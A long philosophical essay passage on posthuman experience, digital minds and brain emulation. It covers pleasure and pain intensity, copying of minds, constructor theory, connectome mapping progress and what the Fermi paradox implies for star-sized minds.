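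The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks such experiences may be too remote to matter to us. *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007) quotes his comparison with dogs. Dogs have a much better sense of smell than we do, but we don't feel obliged to adopt their values. In Agar's view, we have no more reason to adopt the values posthumans would get from their superior senses and intellects.

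Bostrom replies in the same exchange that we don't have to defer to posthumans, because our own values already give us reasons to become posthuman. For example, if avoiding cancer is good at 50, it is still good at 150. He adds that something we can't yet grasp could be valuable to us if we would want to want it once we knew it fully.

His reply works well for health and for more of what we already enjoy, but less well for feelings we can't conceive of, because experiencing them might change what we want. Agar and McDonald, in *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job*, call a change transformative if it significantly alters how much someone values their experiences or achievements, and they warn that too much enhancement threatens our relationships with other people. For example, an enhancement might make Mozart's music seem trivial to someone who loves it, but let her enjoy a new kind of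 music. Whether she has gained depends partly on whether we judge by her old values or her new ones.

Agar's objection is about what humans have reason to want. Even if it succeeds, posthuman experiences could still be possible and very good for the beings who have them.

### Life on gradients of well-being

In 1995 the philosopher David Pearce proposed redesigning living things so that they no longer suffered. They would experience "gradients of bliss", in which some states feel better than others but none feel bad.

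It may seem that such a being would have no reason to take its hand off a hot stove. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, mention a standard result in decision theory that helps to answer this, though they use it for another purpose. If we replace every utility *U* in a being's preferences by

*aU* + *b*, where *a* is positive,

the being makes exactly the same choices. Suppose that leaving a hand on the stove has a utility of −50 and moving it has a utility of +10. Adding 100 to both gives 50 and 110, so the being still moves its hand.

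This shows that good choices don't require negative utilities. They might still require bad feelings, because utilities describe choices and may not match how anything feels. The same result also means we couldn't tell from a being's choices alone whether it was suffering or only slightly less blissful than usual.

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, shows that a person can live well with very little suffering. In 2019 Abdella Habib and colleagues reported that she felt almost no pain and had the lowest possible scores on questionnaires about anxiety and depression. They traced this to two unusual genetic changes. But she often burned herself and didn't notice until she smelled her skin burning. Pearce's proposal would need to keep the warning signal that pain gives most people, which she lacks, and change only how it feels.

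Reducing Suffering's *Why Organisms Feel Both Suffering and Happiness* considers several explanations of why animals have both pleasure and pain, and leaves open whether pleasure alone would be enough. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes a view on which it wouldn't be. If we act mainly to satisfy needs that bother us, complete contentment is the best possible state, and no pleasure ranks above it. This view fits hunger and thirst well, but it fits less well when an unexpected piece of music delights someone who wasn't missing anything.

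### Stronger pleasures than ours

Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution has probably given us stronger pains than pleasures. An animal in a fire can lose all its future offspring within seconds, but no meal or mating can gain it nearly as much that quickly. If the strength of a feeling matches how hard it drives an animal to act, the worst pains should be more intense than the best pleasures. Boredom and tolerance also make our pleasures fade. A designed mind wouldn't need these limits, so its pleasures could be as strong as our worst pains.

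The argument depends on the assumption that the intensity of a feeling matches how strongly it motivates. In the 1950s James Olds found that rats would press a lever thousands of times an hour to stimulate parts of their own brains. Later experiments by Kent Berridge and others showed that animals can want something intensely without seeming to enjoy it more. A designer who increased a machine's motivation might therefore make it obsessive rather than happy.

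Shulman and Bostrom also suggest, more tentatively, that some minds could have pleasures or pains far outside the human range. Even if a feeling reaches its maximum intensity once it takes up all of a being's attention, they say, a larger mind might be "more conscious" and so contain more of that feeling. This is speculation, and it may concern the amount of feeling more than its intensity.

### Whether pleasure and pain cost the same energy

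Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagines computers designed to produce as much pleasure as possible from each joule, and others designed to produce as much pain. He calls the first material hedonium and the second dolorium. If *H* is the number of units of pleasure per joule in hedonium, and *D* the number of units of pain per joule in dolorium, his default expectation is that

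*H* = *D*.

His reason is that pleasure and pain both need links to memory, decisions and conscious reflection, and these links should take about the same resources for both. The evolutionary reasons for pain to be stronger don't apply, because neither material has to survive or reproduce.

A commenter on Shulman's post objects that far more arrangements of a body are deadly than healthy, so we might expect painful states to be easier to produce than pleasant ones. One reply is that this applies to animals because evolution linked pain to damage, and that an artificial mind needn't have that link.

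The Landauer limit doesn't establish that *H* = *D*, though it seems to support symmetry, since the minimum heat released by erasing a bit doesn't depend on what the bit represents. If a programmer swapped the signals for "good" and "bad" throughout a program, along with every response to them, the new program would use as much energy as the old one. But its organisation would also be the same, so a functionalist would expect it to feel the same. Turning pleasure into pain would require a change in organisation, and nobody knows how that would affect energy use.

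Knutsson (2017) raises the more basic problem that nobody has defined the units. He asks whether a joule could produce more "fearons" of fear or "pridons" of pride, and points out that we can't answer without knowing what either unit is. Some philosophers define a unit of pleasure as the smallest difference someone can notice. But a machine could have a huge number of these differences without seeming to feel anything very strongly.

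Knutsson adds that the total amount of pleasure or pain is different from its intensity. A computer that produced the most pleasure per joule might contain countless mild pleasures and no ecstasy. Even if the totals were equal, the worst possible pain could still be more intense than the best possible pleasure. His criticism seems right, and it makes Shulman's equation a reasonable starting guess at best.

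### How intensity scales

Psychologists can measure how the felt strength of a stimulus changes with its physical strength. Stanley Stevens found that many senses roughly follow a power law,

*felt strength* = *k* × (*physical strength*)*ⁿ*.

For brightness his *n* was about 0.33, so a light twice as strong looked only about 26% brighter. For electric shocks it was about 3.5, so doubling the current made the shock feel 11 times as strong, though other experiments gave lower figures. These results come from asking people to match numbers to their sensations as the stimulus changed. The experiments didn't test how feeling would change in a brain with more neurons.

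Pain ratings show that human experience already varies widely. In a survey published in 2021 by Mark Burish and colleagues, 1,604 people with cluster headaches rated the attacks 9.7 out of 10 on average, and women among them rated childbirth 7.2. A scale that stops at 10 can't show whether one pain is twice or a hundred times as bad as another, or what pain beyond the human range might be like.

No study has measured how the greatest possible intensity changes with the size of a mind. The answer would make a large difference. Suppose that a mind using resources *r* has a capacity for well-being of *rᵃ*. If its builders divide a fixed amount *R* equally among *m* minds, the total is

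*m* × (*R*/*m*)*ᵃ* = *m*^(1−*a*) × *Rᵃ*.

If *a* is 0.5, a hundred small minds have ten times the total capacity of one large mind. If *a* is 2, they have a hundredth of the large mind's capacity. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of human size gave the best result. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that they treat benefits spread across many minds as if one mind received them all. The distinction matters here too, because a trillion mildly happy beings would not show that any single being can be happier than a human.

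Physicists know of no limit on how intense an experience can be, but we can conclude little from this because intensity has no physical unit. By Bekenstein's bound, a system of finite size and energy has a finite number of distinguishable states. If its state determines how it feels, there is a maximum intensity it can reach. A larger system has more states, but nobody knows whether any of them would feel more intense. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as open questions how duration affects the value of an experience and whether equally intense pains could differ in how conscious they are.

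### Copying and pausing

A mind stored as a program in ordinary bits could be copied exactly, although quantum mechanics forbids perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. If the mind needed 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, a machine that wrote 10¹² bits per second could copy it in about 83 minutes. The copy would remember the original's life, and nothing in its memories would show that it was the copy.

A machine could also pause the mind by saving its state and stopping the program. If experience depends on the program running, the mind would experience nothing during the pause and would afterwards feel as if it had jumped forward in time. General anaesthesia gives people a similar impression, although their brains stay active.

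### Whether two runs mean two experiences

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom asks whether two computers running exactly the same conscious program with the same inputs produce two experiences or only one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification.

Bostrom defends Duplication by arguing that if Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, and torturing someone would be harmless if an identical brain in the same state already existed elsewhere. The universe may be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere by chance. Unification would then imply that nothing we do can create or prevent any experience.

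Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine science in such a universe. Most observers who measure the radiation that fills space get its true temperature, about 2.7 kelvin, but a few get 3.1 kelvin by mistake. If identical experiences counted only once, the two results would be about equally common among all experiences, so we could learn little about the true temperature from a measurement.

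These are good reasons to reject Unification if the universe is infinite, which nobody has established. Duplication is also the more natural view in a small universe, because it would be odd if my pain depended on what was happening in a distant galaxy. But counting experiences then becomes difficult. Bostrom imagines splitting a computer made of copper wires while it runs a conscious program:

1. Signals travel along each wire.
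2. Someone imagines a plane running lengthwise through each wire, with no current crossing it.
3. A technician slides a thin sheet of insulation into this plane.
4. The technician pulls the two halves apart, which leaves two complete computers.

The process starts with one stream of experience and ends with two. Bostrom thinks the second appears at step 3, when the two halves of each wire become able to work independently. Before then, if something blocked one half of a wire, the current could get past the blockage through the other half.

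Yet the insulation doesn't change any current that actually flows, so the number of experiences would depend on what the current would have done if something had blocked it. Someone who finds this unbelievable could reject Duplication or doubt that running a program is enough to produce experience.

The technician might insulate only some parts of the computer. Duplicating a single logic gate wouldn't duplicate an experience, because a gate is too simple to have one. Duplicating a large enough section for long enough might duplicate part of the stream. The insulation might also let signals through at random. *Quantity of experience* concludes that in some such cases there could be a fractional number of identical experiences, such as one and a half. This follows only if computation produces experience and experiences can be counted as Bostrom describes.

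### Copies that act as one organism

Copies would begin to differ as soon as they received different inputs. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers groups of emulations that cooperate so closely that each member would accept deletion for the good of the group. He calls such a group a superorganism, like an ant colony.

The group could save a worker's state when she was rested and concentrating well. It would start a fresh copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterward. Shulman estimates that this might increase output several times over. It would also stop the copies' values from drifting apart, because none would live long enough to change much.

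Each copy would remember a full life but have perhaps an hour left. If a million copies each worked for an hour, they would have about 114 years of experience between them, but each would remember only her own hour of it. Many people would find this horrifying. But Shulman notes that some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, care less about remaining the same person than about whether their memories and character continue. Someone with this view might see deletion as no worse than forgetting last night's party.

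A 2009 survey that Shulman cites asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. We can't infer from either view how a copy would feel about being one of a million.

A superorganism in this sense needn't have any experience of its own. Shared goals are enough to make its members act together, just as soldiers can act together without sharing a mind.

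Merging copies of a mind would be harder than making them. Two copies that had lived apart for a year might have stored different memories by changing the same connections, and averaging those connections could damage both sets of memories. Physics doesn't seem to forbid a mind with both years of memories, since one brain can already remember many different years. Such a mind might remember spending the same afternoon in Paris and in Tokyo, but we can only guess what this would feel like.

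### Split brains and joined brains

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of these patients two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. He then picked matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of his brain hadn't seen the snow, so it invented a reason.

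Many researchers concluded that the operation had created two conscious minds. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this with tests on two patients. Both could say whether a shape had appeared anywhere in their field of view and point to it with either hand, but they couldn't compare shapes on opposite sides. Pinto's team thinks the operation split perception but left consciousness whole. Others reply that the two halves of the brain could still exchange simple information through deeper parts of the brain, or by watching what the body did.

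Two linked minds might act as one long before engineers had connected all their parts. In 2025 Tyler Santander and colleagues reported that a patient who had kept only about a centimetre of the corpus callosum, the nerve bundle joining the brain's hemispheres, showed little sign of a divided mind. This supports the idea, but it doesn't show how many experiences there would be at each stage of connection.

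Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006 with joined skulls, are the closest known case of joined minds. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the structures that pass most sensory signals to the cortex. Their family and doctors report that each can sometimes see what is in front of the other's eyes, and that one may react when the other tastes something. The twins have different personalities and sometimes disagree. Scientists have published few controlled tests, so it isn't clear how much the twins share.

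If Tatiana sees a toy through Krista's eyes, the girls may share one experience. Or the same signal may produce two similar experiences, one in each brain, as it would if they watched the same television. We might not be able to tell which is true even from detailed reports by both girls, because each can describe only her own experience. Designers of linked software minds could strengthen or weaken the connection in small steps and ask the minds about every change, but they would have the same difficulty counting the experiences.

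## Whether what physics permits can be built

Physics might permit a being far beyond humans that nobody could ever build, though David Deutsch denies this. His 2011 book, which a reader excerpts in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, divides all physical transformations into those that the laws of nature forbid and those that people could achieve "given the right knowledge". If he is right, people with the right knowledge could build any mind that physics permits.

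### Constructor theory

Most theories in physics predict what will happen from a starting state and laws of motion. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) proposed instead describing the world by which transformations can be caused and which cannot. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again. Car factories and catalysts are approximate constructors. He considers a transformation possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could cause it or how well the constructor could keep its ability to cause it again.

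Deutsch and the physicist Chiara Marletto have since developed the theory together. *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014) gives the theory's basic principle, that physicists could express every other law as a statement about which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. Their 2025 paper, *Constructor theory of time*, still defines a possible transformation as one that devices working in a cycle could bring about with unlimited accuracy.

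Deutsch argues as follows that people with the right knowledge could perform any possible task:

1. Suppose that no law forbids a task, yet nobody ever performs it.
2. The reason might be chance, or a lack of knowledge or wealth. Obstacles like these needn't last.
3. Or there might be an obstacle that would remain whatever anyone knew.
4. A true statement that this obstacle must always remain would be a law of nature.
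5. A law would then forbid the task after all, so there can't be an obstacle of this kind.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which counts every permanent obstacle as a law. If nobody could ever build a mind greater than ours, whatever they knew, Deutsch's claim would still be true, because that fact would count as an undiscovered law. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises a similar worry, that the claim amounts to the tautology that we can solve a problem if we know how, but replies that Deutsch is really denying that there are any barriers to knowledge. That would be a substantial claim, but the five steps don't prove it.

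### States that nobody can reach

Deutsch also uses "possible" in a narrower sense than this report does. If a machine could keep working once it existed, but nobody could build it from naturally occurring resources, he counts its task as impossible.

The laws of motion work equally well in reverse, so they permit the pieces of a broken glass to leap off the floor and join up again. This would happen if every atom in the glass, floor and air started with exactly the right velocity, but nobody can arrange that. *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) makes the same distinction between a process that can happen by itself from a suitable starting state and a task that a reliable machine could perform.

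Lloyd's limits and Sandberg's planet-sized designs concern only what the known laws exclude, not how to build a greater mind. Deutsch says that conventional physics can show that a task is impossible, but can't show that one is possible until someone has designed a constructor for it. He hopes that new principles will fill this gap, and suggests that one may be that any properly connected network of possible tasks is itself possible. If so, we could divide the construction of a greater mind into steps and show that it is achievable by showing that each step is possible. He accepts that this principle may be only approximately true. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) is part of a continuing discussion among physicists about how to test the theory.

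Evolution produced human minds from simple chemicals, so there is certainly a way to make them. There is no comparable evidence that Zeus, the diamond planet, can be made.

### Knowledge that nobody can find

Even where a route exists, perhaps nobody will ever find it. Suppose a safe's password is a random string of 71 symbols, each chosen from 50. Anyone who knew the password could open the safe in a minute, but in practice nobody could find it by guessing. By Lloyd's estimate, all the matter in the observable universe has not had time since the Big Bang to try every string of that length.

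Deutsch doesn't promise that people will find the knowledge they need, so the safe doesn't refute him. But it shows how much difficulty the phrase "given the right knowledge" can leave out. The design of a greater mind is probably easier to find than the password, because many designs might work and a partly successful one can guide the next attempt, whereas trying a wrong password doesn't reveal whether it was close. To judge how hard the search would be, we have to look at particular routes.

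### Copying a brain

Emulation is the most concrete route because its builders would copy a working mind instead of inventing one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain that cause its outputs, from a simulation, which only needs to match the outputs. A language model trained on a woman's diary could imitate her style, but if someone asked it about a childhood event she never wrote about, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would remember the event or report that it didn't.

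The work has three stages:

- **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs each slice, software follows every fibre from one slice to the next, and people correct the mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. It doesn't show how strong each connection is or how learning changes it, so researchers also need recordings from living brains.
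- **Modelling.** Researchers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and use the map and recordings to fill in the numbers.
- **Running.** A computer calculates every neuron's next state, many times per second. A real or virtual body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

One of the simplest models treats a neuron as a leaky store of charge:

*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −*V* + *I*,

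where *V* is the neuron's voltage above its resting level, *I* is the input from other neurons (in the same units), and *τ* is the time the charge takes to leak away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *V* returns to zero.

### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project published a connectome of the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Hundreds of scientists and volunteers had corrected the map. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can we run a brain from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes it as the first complete map of a brain that produces fairly complex behaviour.

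Philip Shiu, Kristin Scott and colleagues used the map to build a model in which every neuron follows a leaky equation like the one above. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses. Nobody can measure every neuron's threshold, so they gave all the neurons the same one. When they switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, as it does in a real fly that finds food. They then tested the model's predictions by using light to activate the same neurons in living flies. Троицкий вариант — Наука reports that some predictions were right and others wrong.

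In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and feeds. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a body in a physics simulator. Many neuroscientists objected. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon combined existing models of the brain and body, and seemed to have no model of the nerve cord through which a fly's brain controls its legs.

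The most telling reply is *The digital sphinx*, which connected a model of a worm's brain to a fly's body. After training by trial and error, this mismatched combination also moved convincingly, so a lifelike video is poor evidence that the simulated brain works like the real one. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, responded to Eon's claim by calling for clear definitions and agreed measures of success.

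### From a fly to a human

The largest piece of a mouse brain that researchers have mapped down to individual synapses is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, though people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The consortium had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of these neurons while the mouse watched videos. The largest human sample is about the same size and contains roughly 16,000 neurons, of which researchers have fully checked 104.

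| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped synapse by synapse | Most recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | whole nervous system, in about ten worms | about 50% of neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain scanned, checking under way | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain, in a female and a male | tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% | about 1% of neurons |
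| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% | tiny samples, in patients |

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scanning a human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes of images, although new methods can compress such images up to 128-fold.

The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in today's money for the original roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse map would take up to 17 years, and that human checking alone would cost $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates about five years and $100 million, thanks to better microscopy, coloured labels for neurons and software that checks its own work. At the same price per neuron, about $1.40, a human map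 would cost about $120 billion. But human neurons are larger than a mouse's, so each may cost more to map, and nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at this price.

Running the model may be easier than making the map. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating each mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, simulating a human brain would take 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. About 4,500 to 9,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips would have enough memory, but the links between them might be too slow. Simulating neurons in more detail would take more computing power, memory and bandwidth.

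In 2025 a team used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. No complete map of a mouse's cortex exists, so the team filled in much of the wiring from partial data, and the simulation is not a copy of any particular mouse's brain.

The hardest part may be measuring what living neurons do. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues think physical constraints will keep this extremely difficult in mammals. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review that also treats measurement, not computing power, as the main barrier. Researchers hope to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure determines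 its behaviour, then apply what they learn to mammals. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes a new resource for this work, a zebrafish dataset that combines neural activity and wiring from the same fish.

Nobody knows which details an emulation can leave out. If hormones, supporting cells or individual proteins matter, researchers will have to measure those too. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and on doubts about its feasibility. Even if the model predicted the data well, it might only simulate the brain's activity without reproducing the processes that cause it.

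Forecasts of when a human emulation will be built differ. The Asimov Press essay says its readers could plausibly live to see one, probably within a few decades. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) doubted that one would come soon, partly because past projects had missed their goals, though some thought AI could speed up the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to Sandberg and Bostrom an estimate of about a 50% chance by 2064. These forecasts are opinions, but the main obstacles they mention are a lack of knowledge, tools and money rather than laws of physics.

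A successful brain emulation would at first be only as intelligent as the person it copied. Its builders could then run it faster or try to improve it. If biological naturalism or integrated information theory is right, it would feel nothing on an ordinary computer, however well it worked.

### Altered biology

Genetic engineers would start with a brain that already works and feels, but they would have to identify the genetic variants that matter and change many of them. On Hsu's figures, the average person carries at least 1,000 variants that lower intelligence. For comparison, the pig kidney that surgeons in Boston transplanted into a man in 2024 came from a pig with 69 genetic edits. Selective breeding would avoid editing, but the maize experiment took more than 100 generations, which would be at least 2,500 years in humans.

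Growing a larger brain outside a body would require an artificial blood supply. Laboratories can grow clusters of human neurons, but these reach only a few millimetres across because cells in the middle run out of oxygen. An isolated brain would also need senses and something to learn from. Living bodies solve all these problems, so the difficulty is finding out how to solve them for a brain that evolution never produced.

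### Machines designed from scratch

Engineers can build an intelligent machine without understanding or copying a brain. AI systems already outperform people at some difficult tasks, so this route has advanced furthest towards greater intelligence. Nobody can measure whether it has made progress towards sentience, because there is no reliable test for sentience.

To build a sentient machine on purpose, designers would need to know whether experience depends on computation, physical wiring or life. If it depends on wiring, they would need brain-like hardware. *Futures with Digital Minds* describes present knowledge of how to build such systems as very limited. Designers might also build a sentient machine by accident and never know they had done so.

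### Engineering in space

Planet-sized minds would need materials and energy on a scale far beyond anything people have handled. Mercury is the smallest planet, and its mass is only 0.2% of what Sandberg's Uranos would use. Lifting all of Mercury's material away from its own gravity would take roughly

3*GM*²/5*R* = 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules,

where *M* is the planet's mass and *R* its radius. At humanity's present rate of energy use, this would take about three billion years. The Sun emits the same amount in about 80 minutes, so the builders would need to capture a large share of its light first.

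They could get there quickly with machines that copy themselves. If a one-tonne factory and its copies doubled their total mass every year, using rock and sunlight, they would match the mass of Mercury after about 68 years. Deutsch credits von Neumann with working out the logic in 1948. The machine copies its instructions and then follows them to build another machine. Bacteria do this in as little as 20 minutes, so physics permits it. But bacteria depend on suitable nutrients, and nobody has built a factory that can make all its own parts, including computer chips, from raw rock. Even with such factories, building Zeus would require a way to assemble and cool a solid diamond planet, and there is no detailed plan for that.

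### Why the sky looks empty

If people could eventually build such beings, older civilisations elsewhere might already have done so. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where other civilisations were. A civilisation could spread through the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, according to *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), while the galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old. Yet astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation.

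Whether this is surprising depends on how many civilisations we should expect. People usually estimate the number by multiplying factors such as the number of stars with planets and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates this with nine factors that multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at any one star. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The average of each is 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we choose each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make the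 product tiny. Multiplying the averages leaves out this possibility.

Our real uncertainty is much greater, because nobody knows how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues represent this rate by a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. With that distribution, the average number of civilisations in our galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. They calculated the chance that we are alone before and after accounting for different kinds of silence.

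| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at any of 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in a large survey | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row assumes that some civilisations would settle the galaxy permanently if they could. Without that assumption, the silence changes the odds much less.

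In these calculations, the silence lowers the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of 7 to 10³⁷, but lowers the estimated typical lifetime of a civilisation by at most slightly more than half. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that life is probably rare and that the silence is only very weak evidence that interstellar travel is impossible.

This conclusion comes from their model, which assumes that between 1% and 100% of intelligent species become detectable. If large structures were impossible to build, the true fraction might be far below 1%, which the model doesn't allow for. They accept that the result could change if this fraction were extremely uncertain.

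### Looking for waste heat

A mind that used most of a star's light would have to give off that energy as heat. Astronomers can therefore look for stars that emit more infrared light than expected. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched about five million stars and found seven candidates, all small red ones. The unexplained infrared made up roughly 7–17% of each candidate's total light.

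Dust from colliding planets can produce a similar infrared excess, though astronomers had not seen this kind of dust around such stars. Other researchers suspected that dusty galaxies lay behind the stars, partly because they found radio emission near several of the stars. The WISE space telescope, which supplied the infrared data, could not separate objects so close together in the sky.

In 2025 the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope observed two of the candidates. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report that each star has a background galaxy about one arcsecond away, less than a thousandth of the Moon's apparent width. The galaxies account for the extra infrared. A separate analysis found that the infrared source was slightly offset from the star in most of the seven cases, which suggests that background galaxies explain others too.

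Another survey looked at 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. But these searches work best for fairly warm structures. An object at temperature *T* shines most strongly at a wavelength of about

2,900/*T* micrometres.

Uranos, at 395 kelvin, would be brightest at about 7 micrometres, well within WISE's range of 3.4 to 22. Sandberg's most efficient sphere, at 6 kelvin, would be brightest at about 480 micrometres, where WISE could not detect it. The searches are therefore least sensitive to the most energy-efficient machines.

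### Minds we might not recognise

The historian of science Steven Dick argued in 2003 that most civilisations are probably no longer biological. Ours went from radio to computers in a few decades, and others could be millions or billions of years old. Dick assumed that societies improve their intelligence whenever they can, so he expected old ones to have replaced their biological brains with machines. Such machines might not need radio or planets like ours. But Dick also assumed that greater artificial minds are achievable, so his argument can't be evidence that they are.

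In *Is Physical Law an Alien Intelligence?* (Nautilus, 2016), the astrophysicist Caleb Scharf suggests that advanced life could look like nature. Dark matter makes up about 27% of the universe's mass and energy, and ordinary matter about 5%. If dark matter has a complex structure, he says, a civilisation might have moved into it to escape exploding stars. Or it might store its data in the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which has about 400 photons in every cubic centimetre of space. He also wonders whether living things caused the expansion of the universe to accelerate.

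Scharf presents these ideas as playful speculation, and no observation favours them over ordinary explanations. They are also hard to test, because they would fit almost anything astronomers might see. They are useful because they show that we might fail to recognise a very advanced being. The more likely that is, the less our failure to detect one suggests that none exists.

Other explanations depend on how civilisations behave. Civilisations might be waiting for a colder universe, or they might have stopped growing because exponential growth is unsustainable, as *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* proposes. Sandberg and colleagues point out that explanations like these have to apply to almost every civilisation. If 99% of many civilisations stayed small, the remaining 1% could still fill the galaxy.

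### How much the silence counts

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose we start out 50% confident that star-sized minds are achievable. On Sandberg and colleagues' figures, the chance that our galaxy has another civilisation is about 48% before we take the silence into account. Suppose also that, if such minds are achievable and other civilisations exist, there is a 50% chance that we would have seen one by now. The chance of seeing nothing is then 1 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 76% if such minds are achievable, and 100% if they aren't. Our confidence should fall to

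0.76/(0.76 + 1) = 43%.

We don't know how often life begins, so nobody has good grounds for being sure that the galaxy is full of ambitious civilisations. If someone were sure, and put the chance of seeing nothing at only 1%, the same calculation would reduce their confidence much further, from 50% to about 1%.

The calculation applies only to minds large enough to see from a distance. A mind the size of an office building could run a million times faster than ours on a planet around the nearest star, and our telescopes would not detect it unless it sent a signal. Our failure to detect other minds is therefore weak evidence against star-sized ones and almost no evidence against smaller ones.
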